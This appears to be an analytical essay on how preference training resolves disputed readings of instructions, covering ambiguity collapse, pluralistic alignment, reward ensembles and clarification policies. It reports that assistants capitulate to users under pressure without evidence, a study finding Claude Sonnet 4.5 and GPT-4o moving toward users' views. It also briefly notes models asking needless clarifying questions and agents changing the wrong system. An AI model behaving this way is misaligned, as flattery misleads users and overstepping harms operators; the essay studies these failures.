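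Some models ask for clarification when an instruction is ambiguous. In one example from *ClarEval* (2026), a coding benchmark, a user asks the model to "organize" a list, and GPT-5 Coder asks whether this means sorting it. Weaker models made unsafe assumptions or asked inefficient questions. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compares language models with people in dialogues where one person tells another which objects to place. In one dialogue, "the previous one" could refer to either of two objects. The model asked which was meant and offered both possibilities, but the person had not asked. People also guess, so an assistant that always asked would not be copying ordinary human behavior.

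### The ambiguity-collapse argument

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that language models tend to settle questions of meaning that people ought to be able to debate. Ambiguity collapse occurs when a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model picks one, bypassing the ways people would normally argue about the meaning and justify a choice.

One example is *Snell*, an American insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping." Judge Kevin Newsom consulted a language model about the word's ordinary meaning. It answered with an unqualified yes and a neat explanation, but other prompts produced the opposite answer. Each response gave only one reading, and a test that collected a single answer would have missed that the reading changed with the prompt.

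Judges and other people also have to choose between meanings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons to treat models differently:

- One model may answer a very large number of people, so its habits spread widely.
- People often treat its fluent answer as final, whereas they might use another person's answer as a starting point for their own thinking.
- A court gives reasons under a judge's name, and the losing side can appeal, but a model's choice usually has no such procedure around it.

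They trace the problem to several sources. Training tends to penalize hedging. Developers may give a model broad principles, such as avoiding "harmful" answers, and leave it to decide what they mean. Companies also use models as classifiers that must return one label, while chat interfaces encourage users to expect one answer. If a prompt leaves out details, the model may fill them in with whatever was common in its training data.

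The argument is conceptual and includes no new measurements. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose an interpretation to be useful, and they exclude from it words that clearly have one correct sense in context. Their argument therefore applies to the reset question only if businesses mean different things by the instruction, since a wrong guess about one business's intention would be an ordinary mistake. A developer who trains one response for all of them chooses an interpretation for businesses that had no say in it.

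The tests of question answering, the disputed facts, and the agents that changed the wrong system all support the argument. GPT-5.2 is the clearest exception. It asked clarifying questions in about half of the underspecified office tasks, and often asked more than it needed to. An assistant that does this questions instructions that were already clear, which wastes the user's time. The models in the *HumblePRM* experiment are another exception, because they declined to interpret many ambiguous images before their reward training. Collapse is therefore common in some settings, but it isn't a general result of training.

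Gur-Arieh and colleagues could accept this, since they say collapse is not inevitable. They note that ChatGPT and Claude now often offer several versions when asked to rewrite a text. It is harder to say what evidence would count against their account. They cite a study by He and colleagues in which several AI judges applied the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. For a principle about humanity's benefit, the judges disagreed on 85 percent of the scenarios. He and colleagues saw this as inconsistency to reduce. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think it shows that the principle leaves a moral choice to the model, and say that agreement among the judges might be even more troubling because it would hide that choice.

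On this account, both agreement and disagreement among models can be signs of collapse. This makes sense if the objection is to who decides, since a model decides in both cases. Counting models' answers therefore can't settle the objection, but it can show whether an assistant presents one reading or several and whether users get a chance to choose.

### Why behavior does not reveal its cause

Finding that an assistant always follows the majority's reading wouldn't show that aggregation was responsible. Suppose an assistant gives P, the list, in 98 percent of conversations and L, the incomplete sentence, in the rest. As calculated earlier, a 60–40 split among raters produces this rate at β = 0.1 if the assistant started at 50 percent. An even split would leave the rate at 98 percent if the model started there. With the same β and a 50 percent starting rate, an AI judge that scored P 0.4 points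 above L would also bring the assistant to about 98 percent, without any human labels.

Pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, also limits which readings the model can consider. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes the interpretations a request allows from those a particular model can use, given what it knows. Some message systems cut off a reply after the first full stop, and an assistant that never learned this has one less reason to take the business literally. It might choose P however the raters voted, and if asked to list the possible readings, it would leave out the one it lacked.

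The candidate answers matter too, because raters can choose only among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* compared 15,000 people from five countries with 21 leading models and found that people's preferences varied much more than the models' responses. It also found that standard preference datasets could not teach models the full range of human preferences, because the candidate answers were too alike. If all five candidates were versions of P, a literal rater could not choose L. The labels would show little disagreement, and keeping all of them wouldn't help.

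Written policies can override raters. If a developer's principles require the assistant to respect a business's length limits, it may learn to give L or M, the overlong sentence with every step, even when most raters prefer P. A policy against needless questions could make it commit to one reading, while a policy of checking before acting could make it ask. AI judges also add their own preferences. For example, Zhang and colleagues' judge gave higher scores to answers that listed several readings.

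A trained model's behavior also depends on the situation. *Knowing but Not Showing* found that the same models asked fewer questions once they received supporting passages. A model may ask often when it runs as an agent with a tool for questions, but seldom in an ordinary chat. OpenAI and Google also used different training data, policies and reward signals, so the difference between GPT-5.2's 52 percent and Gemini 3 Flash's zero can't be attributed to one cause. Neither figure shows how raters' disagreements affected training.

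Comparing one model before and after preference training removes some of these differences. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) reports that earlier studies suggest training against a single reward model makes outputs more uniform, but it cites only one for this claim, from 2023. Outputs could also become uniform even if raters were unanimous. The *HumblePRM* experiment compares models before and after reward training, but it changed the reward and involved no human disagreement to aggregate.

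To isolate the effect of aggregation, researchers would need to train copies of one starting model on the same pairs of answers, with the same number of training examples, and change only how they combined the labels. The instructions in the prompts would need wording that conflicts with their likely purpose. The researchers could then sample many answers from each copy, before and after training, and have people sort them by whether they commit to one reading, and which one, or instead blend readings, hedge, list the readings or ask a question. If the copy trained on majority labels gave P far more often than the copy trained on every label, aggregation would be the likely reason.

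## Methods that keep more than one reading

Voting, averaging and pairwise fitting each reduce raters' judgments to one reward signal, and strongly optimizing a model for that signal tends to make it give the same answer nearly every time. Pluralistic alignment is training meant to preserve legitimate differences among people. Researchers have mostly tested it on opinions and factual questions, so we have to reason, partly without direct evidence, about how well it would handle disagreement over what an instruction requires.

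### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralistic assistant. An Overton pluralistic assistant presents all the reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerable assistant faithfully follows whatever perspective someone specifies. A distributional assistant gives each answer as often as a chosen population would give it.

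| Form | What the customer with the reset question receives |
|---|---|
| Overton | Both L, the single sentence that omits most of the steps, and P, the numbered list, with the reading behind each |
| Steerable | L, or M, the overlong sentence with every step, if the business has said that length limits are binding; P if it has said that complete instructions matter more |
| Distributional | P in 60 percent of conversations and L in the other 40 percent |

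Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. L and P would both qualify, but including both in one response would break the one-sentence limit. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that presenting several answers together requires long responses. They also warn of false balance, where a weak answer seems more credible because it appears next to a strong one. An assistant could report how much support each answer has, although they note that language models do this poorly.

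Steerable pluralism suits the reset question better, because a business could settle the dispute by adding a line to its instructions. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of how language models follow different organizations' decision policies, also treats steerable pluralism as the form that fits differences between organizations. In one of its domains, models were about equally accurate in their final decisions even though they followed an organization's decision process to very different degrees. Similarly, if an assistant always gave M, a tester could not tell which reading it had adopted, because M obeys the one-sentence limit and contains every step.

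A business has to notice an ambiguity before it can resolve it, and one that had thought about five-step procedures would probably have written a clearer instruction. For the others, the developer still needs a default and usually chooses one by aggregating raters' judgments.

Distributional pluralism makes sense for simulating a population, for example to test a survey before sending it out. It is an odd way to handle an instruction, because when raters disagree, chance decides which answer each customer gets. Four in ten customers would get the incomplete instructions in L, and two customers of the same business could get different answers on the same day. A business that wanted the list would see the wrong answer in 40 percent of its conversations, and one that needed a single sentence in 60 percent. Always giving P would serve more businesses overall, as calculated earlier. Sorensen and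 colleagues say that this randomness may be undesirable in controlled settings such as customer support.

The target population is also unclear, because businesses may not divide 60–40 as the raters do.

Sorensen and colleagues offer some evidence that current training reduces distributional pluralism. They compared language models' answers to survey questions with people's answers, using a distance measure that is 0 when the two distributions match. The distance from American respondents rose from 0.43 for the pretrained version of Llama 2 7B to 0.56 for the aligned version, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. The main exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, where the distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44. A spread of answers is natural for opinions and self-descriptions like these, but in customer support a narrower spread might be an improvement.

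### Reward functions that vote like the raters

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with a small set of them, called an ensemble. Each reward function in the ensemble has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. On any pair of answers, each function votes for the one it scores higher:

predicted share preferring A to B = total weight of the functions that score A above B

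The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, this share matches the share of raters who prefer A. Its calibration error is the average squared difference between the two shares.

Two functions can match the raters exactly on the reset question. One has a weight of 0.6 and ranks the answers P, M, L, and the other has a weight of 0.4 and ranks them L, M, P. Their weighted votes give 60 percent for P over M, M over L and P over L. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can match all three percentages. A single function that votes must put its whole weight on one answer in each pair, so its squared error on a 60–40 pair is at least 0.4², or 0.16.

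The ensemble also captures that the raters who like P are the ones who dislike L, because each function ranks both answers. Predicting a separate spread of scores for each answer loses this information.

Halpern and colleagues learn the ensemble without knowing which rater gave which label. They argue that grouping raters by demographic traits assumes stable preferences within each group, while people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. But without identities, the labels cannot show which mix of raters produced them. Both of these populations give 60 percent on all three pairs:

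| Population | Rankings | Favorite answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two readings | P, M, L (60%); L, M, P (40%) | P 60%, L 40% |
| Five views | P, M, L; P, L, M; M, P, L; M, L, P; L, P, M (20% each) | P 40%, M 40%, L 20% |

An ensemble that copied the second population would be perfectly calibrated to raters from the first. If developers trained one assistant on each reward function and chose among the assistants in proportion to the functions' weights, customers would get the blend, M, 40 percent of the time, even though no actual rater ranks it first. Halpern and colleagues accept that nobody can recover the true mix from pairwise shares alone. They suggest asking raters to rank several answers or pick the best of several, which would distinguish these two populations.

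They prove several results about what an ensemble can achieve:

- Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. This is true even for one prompt with the raters' exact shares available.
- A small ensemble can come close. If developers could copy the preferences of k raters chosen at random, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five functions would bring it to 0.01, a typical gap of about 10 percentage points between predicted and actual shares. The proof shows only that such an ensemble exists, since developers never see any rater's full preferences.
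- Developers can remove extreme functions at a limited cost in calibration. A function counts as extreme if it disagrees with randomly chosen raters far more often than the best possible function does, with a threshold of at least twice the best rate.
- An ensemble that fits enough recorded comparisons will also do well on new ones. With only a few raters per pair, the recorded shares are noisy. On a 60–40 pair with four raters, even a perfect ensemble would show an average squared error of 0.06. This extra error is the same for every ensemble, so comparing ensembles by their recorded error still works.

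The threshold for extreme functions would keep the literal reading here. The purposive function disagrees with a random rater 40 percent of the time, and the literal one 60 percent, well below the cutoff of 80 percent (twice 40). But the test averages over prompts, so it could also miss a function that behaves normally on almost all prompts and badly on a few important ones.

In practice, Halpern and colleagues train the functions one at a time, a procedure they describe as a heuristic. The first function learns from soft labels, and each later one learns from the error that remains. The researchers then refit the weights. Suppose the first function votes for P over L. If the data list P first, the remaining error is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. No function can predict a share below zero, so the next one fits best by voting for L, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 then match the raters. If the data list L first,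 the remaining error is +0.4. The next function fits best by predicting a 40 percent share for L, which still leaves P ahead, so the ensemble learns nothing about the minority from this pair.

Ensembles of up to eight functions, each built on Llama-3-8B, were tested on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. On held-out prompts, two to four functions were enough to beat the best possible single function that votes all or nothing. The gains tapered off at around six functions.

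That benchmark is easy to beat. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 60 percent share for a single pair. The ensemble's advantage should appear when assistants are trained, because assistants trained on separate functions would keep both answers available, while a single assistant could still end up giving P almost every time. Halpern and colleagues did not train the assistants, but they had each function rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed substantially. The functions are therefore distinct, but this does not show that any of them represents a coherent reading of instructions.

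Once developers have several assistants, they can use them in the three ways that Sorensen and colleagues describe. They can show every assistant's answer or merge the answers into one, choose the assistant that fits a declared preference, or pick one at random by weight. For the reset question, merging could blend the readings again and random choice would leave the reading to chance, so a declared preference looks like the best option. Someone would still have to work out which assistant reads instructions literally, since training does not label them.

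### Rewarding a list of readings

Developers can also train one assistant to state the readings itself. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does this for differing perspectives. It trains a single small model, whereas an earlier system needed several community-specific models and another to summarize their outputs. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) do something similar for ambiguous questions, which are closer to the reset question. They trained Qwen3 4B Instruct, an open model with four billion parameters, to list up to five readings of a request and answer each one.

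Training requires only the set of valid answers to each question, which annotators often supply simply by disagreeing. A program matches each of the model's answers to at most one valid answer and gives every match a similarity score from 0 to 1. If the question has several valid answers, the reward is recall:

recall = total similarity of the matches / number of valid answers

If it has only one, the reward is precision:

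precision = total similarity of the matches / number of answers the model gave

In an example that illustrates the rewards, the question about Malaysia's independence has two valid answers, 1957 and 1963, while a question that names the Federation of Malaya has only one, 1957.

| Question | Model's answers | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| When did Malaysia become independent? | 1957 | 0.5 |
| When did Malaysia become independent? | 1957, 1963 | 1 |
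| When did Malaysia become independent? | 1957, 1963, 1965 | 1 |
| When did the Federation of Malaya become independent? | 1957 | 1 |
| When did the Federation of Malaya become independent? | 1957, 1963 | 0.5 |

The reward does not penalize a wrong extra answer to an ambiguous question, so only the clear questions discourage long lists. Saparina and Lapata also repeated ambiguous examples until they outnumbered clear ones three to one. If a model cannot tell which kind of question it faces, giving both dates earns 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.88 on average, while giving one earns about 0.63. With equal numbers of each kind, the two choices would earn the same.

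Saparina and Lapata tested the method on questions about a passage of text and on requests to search a database. They compared it with prompting alone and with ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, using the same model. Full coverage is the share of ambiguous questions for which the model found every valid answer. The figures for text questions come from an AI judge.

| Method | Text: full coverage | Text: precision on clear questions | Database: full coverage | Database: precision on clear questions |
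|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 45.5% | 40.6% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 20.3% | 70.6% | 58.8% | 74.7% |
| Recall and precision rewards | 61.0% | 40.7% | 74.1% | 74.7% |

The rewards gave the best coverage on both tasks. But on text questions, precision on clear questions was no better than with a prompt alone, and on average well over half of the listed answers were spurious. Saparina and Lapata attribute this to a bias toward extra interpretations, and argue that when safety is at stake, giving too many plausible readings is better than making one mistake silently. On database requests, where a program could check each answer exactly, coverage was higher than with fine-tuning and precision was no lower.

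The skill also carried over to a database benchmark that the model had not trained on. The model covered every reading for 49.1 percent of the questions, compared with 9.1 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. In a separate check, human judges found that the stated readings fit the corresponding answers about 90 percent of the time.

Sampling many separate answers from a model recovered the different readings less well than this training did. An instruction may therefore have other reasonable readings even if an assistant gives P every time a developer samples it.

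Saparina and Lapata's system also outperformed a published system that asks clarifying questions, scoring 83.0 against 75.1 on similarity to the correct answers. The two systems use different underlying models, so the gap is not enough to conclude that listing readings is better than asking.

The recall reward keeps the set of readings but not how many raters support each one, so an answer that one rater in twenty supports earns as much as one that the other nineteen support. Neither reward takes length into account, so if raters supplied both L and P as valid answers to the reset question, training would favor giving both, against the business's instruction.

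### Pricing questions and words

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained an assistant to choose between answering directly, listing several answers and asking a question. The assistant receives two prices with each request, and its reward is

accuracy − α × (clarifying questions asked) − β × (words in the final answer)

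Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, α is the penalty for asking a question, and β is the penalty for each word. Suppose someone asks when Malaysia became independent, and there is an 85 percent chance that they mean 1957. A direct answer takes one word. Giving both dates takes nine ("1957 for Malaya, 1963 for the formation of Malaysia"). Asking first leads to a correct one-word answer.

| Price of a question | Price of a word | Answer directly | List both | Ask first |
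|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 80 | 55 | **95** |
| 20 | 0.1 | 84.9 | **99.1** | 79.9 |
| 20 | 5 | **80** | 55 | 75 |

The best choice depends on how much weight we give to drawbacks such as length and follow-up questions. A voice assistant for drivers might penalize length heavily, for example, while a user who dislikes follow-up questions might penalize those heavily.

During training, a second model plays the user. It is given one reading of the request, answers any clarifying question, and picks out the part of the assistant's reply that fits that reading. For each request and pair of penalties, Berant and colleagues find the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across all readings, then train the assistant on the best conversations that followed that sequence. Averaging prevents the assistant from learning to guess merely because one guess happened to be right.

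The experiment compared a trained version of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, with the same model given only a prompt that explained the penalties. The table shows how often each version asked a question or listed several answers when a request was ambiguous. The best-in-hindsight row shows the rates for the actions that turned out to earn the most.

| Model | AmbigQA: asked | AmbigQA: listed | PACIFIC: asked | PACIFIC: listed |
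|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 67% | 64% | 18% | 47% |
| Trained with prices | 40% | 18% | 43% | 15% |
| Best in hindsight | 36% | 11% | 43% | 14% |

On AmbigQA, a set of factual questions, the prompted model asked questions and listed answers too often, and did so almost as often on unambiguous requests. On PACIFIC, which uses financial documents, it listed too many answers but asked too few questions. Training brought both rates close to the best available on both sets and improved accuracy.

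Larger models did not always adjust to the penalties either. On AmbigQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked questions 24 percent of the time when there was no penalty for asking and 50 percent when the penalty was 20 points. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often when the penalty applied, dropping from 34 to 22 percent, but it still usually listed several answers even when the penalty for words was high. The trained Gemma model dropped from 55 to 18 percent.

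The trained model was better at adjusting how often it used each behavior overall than at choosing which requests to change its behavior on. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures whether it changed its behavior on the requests where a change was best, it scored 0.47 on AmbigQA when the penalty for asking a question changed and 0.12 when the penalty per word changed. The task is also easier than real conversation because the simulated users always know what they meant.

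A penalty per word captures part of what the business wanted when it wrote "Answer in one sentence." P has 34 words and L has 12. If P solves the customer's problem every time and L does so one time in ten, L earns the higher reward only when the penalty is more than about 4 points per word. By setting the penalty, the business would decide how much completeness to give up for brevity. But the formula counts words, not sentences, so M, with 39 words, would score just below P at any penalty if both worked equally well. A business whose message system cuts replies off after the first full stop needs a strict one-sentence rule, which a per-word penalty can't express.

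### Fixing the reading before anyone labels

A rival approach is to tell raters how to interpret instructions before they judge any answers. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with AI judges, using twelve interpretive strategies from American law. The Narrow strategy corresponds to textualism, which follows a rule's words, and the Broad strategy corresponds to purposivism, which follows the rule's purpose. The other ten come from more specific conventions that judges use to interpret statutes.

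They adapted 56 rules from the Anthropic principles mentioned earlier and asked five open models whether the responses in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. When Narrow and Broad led to opposite verdicts, a judge with no instructions about interpretation usually gave the Broad verdict.

He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all five judges agree, about 0.72 when they split four to one and about 0.97 when they split three to two. For the five most disputed rules, they then gave all the judges the same strategy, testing one strategy at a time on 5,000 conversations. Judges without a strategy had the highest or nearly the highest entropy on every rule. Many of the strategies reduced disagreement on a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only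 a few did on a rule about caring only for humanity's benefit.

He and colleagues chose those five rules because the judges disagreed most about them without a strategy, which makes an improvement easier to find. They are also wrong to argue, in their theoretical section, that restricting judges to fewer strategies cannot increase entropy. If nine strategies out of ten lead to "complies" and one does not, entropy is about 0.47. Keeping only one strategy of each kind raises it to 1. Choosing a single strategy avoids this problem, provided that the judges follow it in the same way.

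The researchers also had a model rewrite rules until one judge using all twelve strategies gave more consistent verdicts. One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty. The rewritten rule prohibited promoting or condoning them, and its entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but a response that never mentions torture clearly satisfies the second version and arguably fails the first.

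Of these methods, this comes closest to the split between literal and purposive readings, but the Broad strategy tends to widen a rule's scope, whereas a purposive reading can also narrow it, as when a restaurant that bans dogs admits a guide dog. In addition, the judges were AI models applying general principles, and He and colleagues did not train an assistant on their verdicts.

Developers could apply the idea to the reset question by telling raters to treat every length limit as binding. Nearly all the labels would then favor L or M over P, and the reward model would learn a clear rule, though it might be the wrong one for the business. He and colleagues concede that consistent judgments do not necessarily follow the rulemaker's intent.

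The two approaches can work together. Developers could have raters judge each pair of answers once under a literal strategy and once under a purposive one, and store the strategy with each label so that the reading is no longer hidden context. An assistant trained on both sets of labels could follow whichever strategy a business selected, and raters would disagree less within each set than they do in the mixed labels now.

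### Objections and replies

The author of an instruction usually meant one thing by it. In that case, the 60–40 split reflects raters' uncertainty about what the author meant, and an assistant that keeps both readings is keeping a wrong guess. This is a good reason not to give customers L and P in proportion to the vote. It is a weaker reason to discard the split, because a developer could use it to find instructions worth checking with their authors. Some authors, however, never considered the case at hand. A business that wrote "Answer in one sentence" with questions about opening hours in mind may have had no view about five-step resets, and would have to form one now.

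Listing readings also takes up users' time. Berant and colleagues note that lists are awkward on small screens and in spoken conversation, and Saparina and Lapata's results on text questions show how easily an assistant can learn to list answers that nobody needs. Penalizing each word reduces the problem, as does having software read the list instead of a person. Saparina and Lapata's labeled format would let an agent follow several readings at once and compare the results. Neither approach helps with the reset question, because the list itself breaks the disputed limit.

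Businesses often want every customer to get the same treatment, and a customer who receives L may reasonably complain if a neighbor received P. This objection rules out distributional pluralism for customer support, but not steerable pluralism, which gives each business consistent answers while allowing businesses to differ. Steerable pluralism takes more work, because the developer has to train an assistant that follows either reading reliably or, in Halpern and colleagues' approach, store and run a separate assistant for each reward function.

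A minority reading may also be wrong, for example when it comes from careless raters. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a distributional assistant would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and suggest limiting it to reasonable answers. Halpern and colleagues remove reward functions that disagree too often with the raters. Both safeguards depend largely on how many people agree, which is a poor guide when the minority knows something the majority does not. A single rater who knows that a business's message system cuts off long replies would be right to choose L or M against everyone else. Asking raters what they thought the instruction required would help separate a careless minority from an informed one.

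Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that covering many views is not enough if the assistant abandons them when a user pushes back. Suppose 60 percent of users hold one view, 40 percent hold another, and the assistant agrees with each user. Its answers would match the population's split exactly, but each user would hear only their own opinion.

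The researchers wrote 198 two-turn conversations on subjects such as health, finance and work. In each, a user asks for guidance while expressing an opinion, then insists on it without offering new evidence. Human coders recorded whether the assistant's second reply acknowledged the limits of its view, named the tension with other views, and either gave reasons for keeping its position or changed it for a good reason. The score for each conversation multiplies the three results, so failing any one of them gives a score of 0.

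| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (198 conversations) | GPT-4o (100 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved toward the user's view | 73% | 81% |
| Changes of position made for a good reason | 18% | 11% |
| Changes of position made only under pressure | 49% | 62% |
| Average score, from 0 to 1 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Vishwarupe and colleagues present this as an illustration, and there are reasons for caution. The users' claims were broadly correct in a third of the conversations, so moving toward the user may have been the right response in those cases. The coders also had to record a change as capitulation whenever its basis was unclear, which probably inflates the capitulation figure, although the paper describes it as a lower bound. Both models scored best on questions that evidence could settle and worst on interpersonal and professional ones.

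The objection applies to instructions as well as opinions. An assistant might tell the customer to unplug the device, then drop the step when the customer replies, "I'm sure it's just the button." Or a business might set the assistant to keep every reply to one sentence, and a customer might demand the full list. The customer's insistence isn't evidence of what the business meant, so an assistant that follows the business's chosen reading should keep to it, perhaps by offering M or a link to the manual. Tests of steerable assistants could include a second turn in which the customer presses for the other reading.
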